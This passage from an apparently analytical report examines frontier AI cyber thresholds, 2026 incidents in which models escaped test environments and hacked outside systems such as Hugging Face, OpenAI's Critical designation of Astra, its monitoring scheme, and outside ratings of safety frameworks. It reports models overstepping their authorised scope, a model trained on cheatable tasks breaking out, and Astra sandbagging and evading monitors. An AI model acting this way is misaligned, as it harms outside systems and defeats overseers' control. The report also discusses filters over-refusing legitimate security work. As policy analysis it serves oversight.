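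Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five at AISI, whereas Anthropic found a break-in in about one run in 23,500. Much of the difference probably comes from the test conditions, since most of Anthropic's test environments had no internet connection. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that going outside the exercise seemed to be the only way to succeed. These errors do not explain every case, because the model also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

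Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. One of its unfinished models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the environment, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### Why a rule at release comes too late

Developers wrote the cyber thresholds mainly to address misuse by people who want to do harm, and refusals, filters and identity checks are all meant to stop such people. In these incidents, testers with no harmful intent were running the models, and the models went further than the testers had intended. AISI concluded that harm could now also come from capable agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope" inside a laboratory or another place with privileged access.

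OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that the safeguards on their public models would have prevented their own incidents. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means that the companies had the necessary protections and were not using them in the tests. If a developer finishes training a model in March, tests it until June and releases it in July with excellent filters, a rule that applies at release protects the public from July onward. From March to June, the model may make thousands of attempts at hacking tasks with its filters off. A release rule that requires stricter testing would add to these attempts, so it can increase the risk of incidents during testing while reducing misuse after release.

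A threshold for hacking ability could also miss the danger even if it applied during testing. In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords and did not find or exploit any complex flaws. That takes far less skill than OpenAI's High level describes. The incidents happened because a moderately skilled model had an open connection and kept going. For this kind of harm, requiring isolation and live monitoring for every capable agent makes more sense than waiting for a particular score. High ability still matters when the environment is sealed, since OpenAI's models needed a zero-day to get out.

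There is dispute over how far the models were at fault, and Anthropic changed its own account. On July 30 it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blamed both. It faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

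Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed, because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to put success above other limits. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment doesn't prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If models learn this behavior in training, safeguards have to cover training too.

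OpenAI's framework was better prepared for this than a rule that applied only at release, because it requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical and before large-scale internal use for models rated High. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic had been working to strengthen security across the company since April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but admitted that this effort had not covered evaluations.

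### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's staff reached their first conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, either build zero-day exploits against hardened systems or run a new kind of attack on them. OpenAI added that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

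On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dropped the earlier doubt and designated Astra's cyber capability Critical. Because Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench might have reflected leaked answers, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. During the test, it also found two zero-days and used them in an attack, which a model could not have done by remembering published answers.

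Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, it escaped the sandbox that is supposed to contain malicious web pages and ran commands on the host computer.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it falls somewhat short of the literal definition of Critical. OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, whereas its framework refers to "many" critical systems and exploits of every severity. OpenAI did not say which of the two routes to Critical the model had met, only that the evidence as a whole was enough. It could have cited the word "many" to keep Astra at High, but it chose the stricter reading, and the model's later success on AISI's hardest cyber range supported that choice.

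### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

OpenAI slowed several kinds of work between July and September, most of it reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks:

| Work | What OpenAI did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| RL training on its latest models intended for release | Paused | Two weeks |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Paused by August 7 | Much of it was still on hold on August 18 |
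| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Held back | Until August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held back | Still on hold on September 1 |
| General release of Astra | Delayed | Until September 3, 27 days after the first warning |

Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. It is less clear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, so the two-week pause is weak evidence that the threshold worked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face specifically, but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after that incident to strengthen its training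 systems.

A serious incident was evidently enough to make Anthropic, like OpenAI, stop some of its work, even though Anthropic had no cyber threshold. After its incidents, it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and kept higher-risk RL tasks on hold for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had argued in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

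The threshold had a clearer effect on Astra. Once OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical, it applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools. It cited the framework as the reason for both the designation and the requirement for stronger safeguards. Astra had not broken into anything, so without the threshold OpenAI would have had less reason to treat it differently from other advanced models.

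Even here, OpenAI had room to interpret its own rule. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development, and some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could fairly answer that it did not yet know whether Astra was Critical, and that the permitted work met a higher standard. But by the time it designated Astra Critical, 25 days after the first warning, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough for release, so it never officially considered the model Critical and the safeguards inadequate at the same time.

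OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its executives decide, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI had promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test Astra's abilities, and outside testers looked for ways around the model's safeguards. The framework gave none of these outsiders a veto over the release.

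OpenAI's announcements did not give an original launch date, so it is hard to tell whether 27 days was a long delay. If the company had planned to release Astra in mid-August, the threshold delayed it by about three weeks. If it had always planned on September, the threshold may have required a great deal of engineering work without delaying the release. Either way, Astra tested the framework more firmly than GPT-5.3-Codex had in February, because OpenAI restricted work on the model before release as well as adding safeguards at launch.

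### New monitoring and what it cost

OpenAI's new monitoring begins with detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and written reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm was false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

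This reverses the approach that failed in June, when staff looked at an alert and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, staff should stop a test when they are in doubt. An agent could still do considerable damage in an hour, so OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strongly. Its monitoring of the released model can stop suspicious activity automatically.

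OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varied widely. At that rate, monitoring $50 million worth of testing would cost another $10 million. That is a large recurring cost for a company short of computing power, and it will rise as the company tests more.

Monitoring also has a problem that more spending may not fix. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) conceded that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in its reasoning, and in ordinary tests Astra broke fewer safety restrictions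 than its predecessor.

These results matter for thresholds as well as for monitoring, because a low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying. This doesn't cast doubt on Astra's high scores, since a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming. But if a later model scored below Critical, OpenAI would need other evidence that the model had not held back.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

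OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after the designation, and called it the most capable model it had made broadly available. It limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

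Most users therefore got a Critical model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, so it matters how well the blocking works. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once.

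The risk should be lower than the refusal rate suggests, because refusal is only one layer of protection. Separate classifiers check conversations, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and investigates suspected abuse afterward. It had also tested these layers against jailbreaks found in earlier models. Still, given the refusal rate, OpenAI could not rely on the model's training alone.

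OpenAI based its test for unauthorized action on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the break-in had happened and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a very relevant test, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and had trained Astra to respect such boundaries, so the result is less informative about situations nobody has anticipated.

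### The promised rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On August 18 OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and release. It is unclear whether the company has done so. In September it still judged Astra by the definitions in the framework's April 2025 version, which appears to have remained the latest in early December. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28, before the promise, is a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

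The delay matters because OpenAI set out many of its new requirements in blog posts. These include the 30-minute rule, the isolation of risky work and the monitoring of every tool-using run with Astra. The framework requires adequate safeguards at Critical but doesn't specify them, so OpenAI could drop one of these measures and argue that the rest were sufficient. A revised framework could make the measures conditions for training and testing. It could also settle two questions that came up with Astra: how much work must stop when OpenAI can't rule out Critical, and who besides OpenAI must agree before that work resumes.

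### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic took its next precaution even earlier in development. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said no specific incident had prompted it.

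Johnson presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Rojas and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, both report that the delay applies to the start of pretraining. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, for no fixed period, because its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. It had also limited its employees' use of one finished model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

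Together these measures covered risks before training, inside the company and after release, a wider scope than any cyber threshold then in force. Hacking was one of the dangers that prompted them, since a model might help criminals or attack systems on its own. But Anthropic did not tie any of the measures to a level of hacking ability.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. It planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, giving testers some time to find faults before they could carry over to later models. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were already working inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. Their presence partly answers the complaint that developers judge their own safeguards, although access does not give the evaluators power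 to stop a release.

Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted the industry to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic slowed down alone, and its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, and the commercial cost of starting a model six weeks late would not appear until much later, but the rise gives little support to the fear that investors will punish any developer that delays a model for safety.

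## How outside reviewers and lawmakers have judged the treatment of cyber

Both of the main outside rating projects have given Anthropic's safety framework the highest marks, even though Anthropic is the only one of the three leading developers without a cyber threshold. The projects grade how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, and neither scores cyber separately.

### What the ratings measure

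The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, ranging from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblowing. Seven independent experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

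In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and assessed only what companies had promised in their frameworks. A company scored higher for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may".

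| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | Stelling and colleagues, framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | 18% |
| Amazon | Not rated | Not rated | 18% |

The percentages are low partly because the study applies a standard that nuclear operators took decades to reach. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score only 51 percent. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent.

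Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had cyber on its watch list. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

METR compares policies without grading them. It correctly counts Anthropic's among nine with capability thresholds, but the count alone doesn't show that Anthropic has thresholds only for other dangers and none for cyber.

### Where cyber appears

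The Future of Life Institute treats cyber as one part of its evidence on dangerous-capability tests. For the five companies that had reported cyber risk tests on their flagship models, its experts saw roughly this:

| Model | Decision on cyber under the company's framework | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | "Not applicable" | Solved 96% of Cybench puzzles at the first attempt; similar to Claude Opus 4.6 overall |
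| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | High, below Critical | Could not build complete exploits against hardened real targets by itself |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Moderate | Would not materially change the threat from intrusions, mass exploitation or scams |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No risk level assigned | Similar to other leading models, well below human experts |

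Of the other four companies, only Z.ai had published a cyber result, and it presented the score as a measure of the model's ability without assessing the risk.

Anthropic had tested its model about as seriously as OpenAI had, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models. The companies differed in what the results could trigger. Even so, all three leading developers got a C+ for risk assessment, and Anthropic got the best grade for its framework. When explaining the framework grades, the institute that publishes the index criticized Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks but did not mention any company's treatment of cyber. Individual experts may have marked Anthropic down for the missing cyber threshold, but their grades are confidential, so the index doesn't show whether the omission lowered its grade.

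Stelling and colleagues say more about cyber because they compared versions of the same framework. They lowered Google DeepMind's score after it merged its two cyber levels into a single vaguer one. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. In August, xAI published its final framework without them. xAI broke no rule, since the draft was not yet in force, but the thresholds gave the public no protection because xAI dropped them a month after a model exceeded them.

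Another of the study's criteria, relevant to the attacks of 2025 and 2026, is whether a company watches for growing danger in the outside world, such as more successful cyberattacks using AI, and treats it as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on this criterion. If Anthropic had adopted such a trigger, the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 could have obliged it to reconsider its safeguards, regardless of how its models scored on hacking puzzles.

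Anthropic was one of only three companies to score above 10 percent for explaining why they had left some risks out. That score fits its old policy, which gave reasons for having no cyber threshold, better than its current one, which gives none.

### Vague levels and unstated risks

Reviewers complain most often that companies do not say what result would make them act. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less for numerical danger thresholds, and all twelve did for numerical standards that misuse safeguards must meet. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds more measurable.

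Critics also complain that no company says how much risk it would accept. OpenAI quantifies severe harm but not its probability. Suppose its staff estimated that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $200 billion cyberattack. The expected damage would be $200 million a year. An outsider could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI considers that acceptable, and two of its executives could reasonably disagree.

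OpenAI responds that threshold decisions require a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, because tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at establishing one. That is fair, but OpenAI could still write warning scores like the three it used for GPT-5.3-Codex into its framework and let experts publicly overrule them.

### Companies that judge themselves and rewrite the rules

The companies also decide whether their own models are safe enough. The index's experts objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had a senior officer dedicated to its framework.

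The experts found two weaknesses in the outside testing that companies can cite in their defense. Developers often pay the testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. After the experts wrote this, OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which seems to support their criticism.

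Reviewers' harshest comments are about developers' freedom to rewrite their commitments. One expert said Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by retreating from its promise to pause unilaterally. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

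Anthropic replies that it always meant its policy to be a "living document". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offers some support for the change, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It adds that whether the change does good on balance will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done for their own changes.

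This defense works better for the promise to pause than for cyber. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it did more to guard against hacking than it had promised. It could easily have kept a commitment to do what it was already prepared to do.

### The complaint that safeguards block too much

The rating projects mostly push companies toward stronger safeguards. Many people who work in security have the opposite complaint, that filters already stop them from doing their jobs. Rohlf similarly objects that AI governance defines cyber defense too narrowly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both conceded that their safeguards catch some legitimate work.

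Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate security questions than criminal ones, because most of the questions are legitimate. Suppose users send a model a million security questions, 1 percent of them from criminals, and a filter blocks 99 percent of the criminals' questions and 5 percent of the rest. It would block 9,900 questions from criminals and 49,500 legitimate ones, so five out of every six blocked questions would be legitimate.

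Stelling and colleagues suggest, as examples of a measurable standard, a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent or a refusal rate above 99 percent. A company could meet either by having its model refuse to discuss security at all. The index includes benchmarks for "appropriate refusals", but these cover refusals in general, and none of its 37 indicators is devoted to how much legitimate security work a company obstructs. A better standard would limit both how many dangerous requests a model answers and how many legitimate ones it refuses.

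A company can lift filters for people it has vetted. Anthropic also experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. If that works, even a vetted defender gains little from an unfiltered version, because the model itself is less capable at cyber tasks. Verification programs therefore address the complaint about filters much better than the complaint about reduced abilities.

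Some of the index's experts have the opposite concern. One pointed to cybersecurity as a case where alignment is arguably working "too well", since a model trained to be helpful may also help a criminal. Both complaints can be true of the same model, which may refuse a hospital's security engineer who asks directly for an exploit but help a thief who splits the request into harmless-looking parts.

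### How the law entered

As GovAI notes, the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code lists cyber offense as a systemic risk. Signatories must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office and run tests that are at least state of the art and produce reproducible results. Anthropic's reduced cyber testing of Claude Opus 4.1 would be much harder to justify under such a rule.

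California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 contain similar requirements. In California, a company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI in February 2026 depended on that kind of question. The maximum penalty is also modest, at a tenth of what OpenAI set aside that month in credits for defenders.

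A law that fines developers for breaking their own commitments can give them a reason to keep those commitments vague. A regulator can easily check a promise to withhold any model that breaks into a test network in three of ten attempts, but can check very little in a promise to prevent "severe" harm. If the fine for breaking either promise is the same, the developer that made the clearer one has taken on more legal risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but regard this as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to be vague by requiring developers to state a threshold for each danger.

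### Whether a compliance document can supply the missing threshold

The laws have led companies to write compliance frameworks alongside their original safety frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's compliance framework both define severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The dollar threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least 200 times higher.

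OpenAI sorts cyber ability into three tiers in this document. The upper two repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. The lowest covers models that materially help attackers with known methods, which partly restores the kind of level OpenAI abolished in 2025. The middle tier also refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which partly answers Stein-Perlman's objection that a model might greatly help human hackers before it could automate their work.

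OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets risk levels and requires a response to them. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. The framework's weak point is that OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, and reaching a tier does not by itself trigger a particular safeguard. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. It would therefore not cover much of the danger exposed in July 2026, when models attacked real systems during testing.

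OpenAI's compliance document adds legal backing to cyber thresholds the company already had. Such a document matters more for Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber thresholds. The threshold in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is low enough that a cyberattack could meet it, so the company must consider cyber risk under that framework, though its main policy does not require it to.

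A legal duty to carry out promised assessments is stronger than the old watch-list entry, because a company that skips an assessment now risks a fine. But it is not a binding threshold unless the company's framework also says what level of hacking ability requires which response. Without that, two developers with equally dangerous models could both follow their frameworks, yet one could decide that its filters reduce the risk to an acceptable level and release its model, while the other decides they don't and waits. A binding threshold would require the same minimum precautions from both, because their models had the same test result.

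Of Anthropic's two documents, Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive. A regulator might choose the other, since a legal duty does not depend on how comprehensive a document is.

Governments can also act without relying on a company's framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with its cyber safeguards in place, and within days the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the model suspended under an export-control directive. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, even though OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a cyber threshold.
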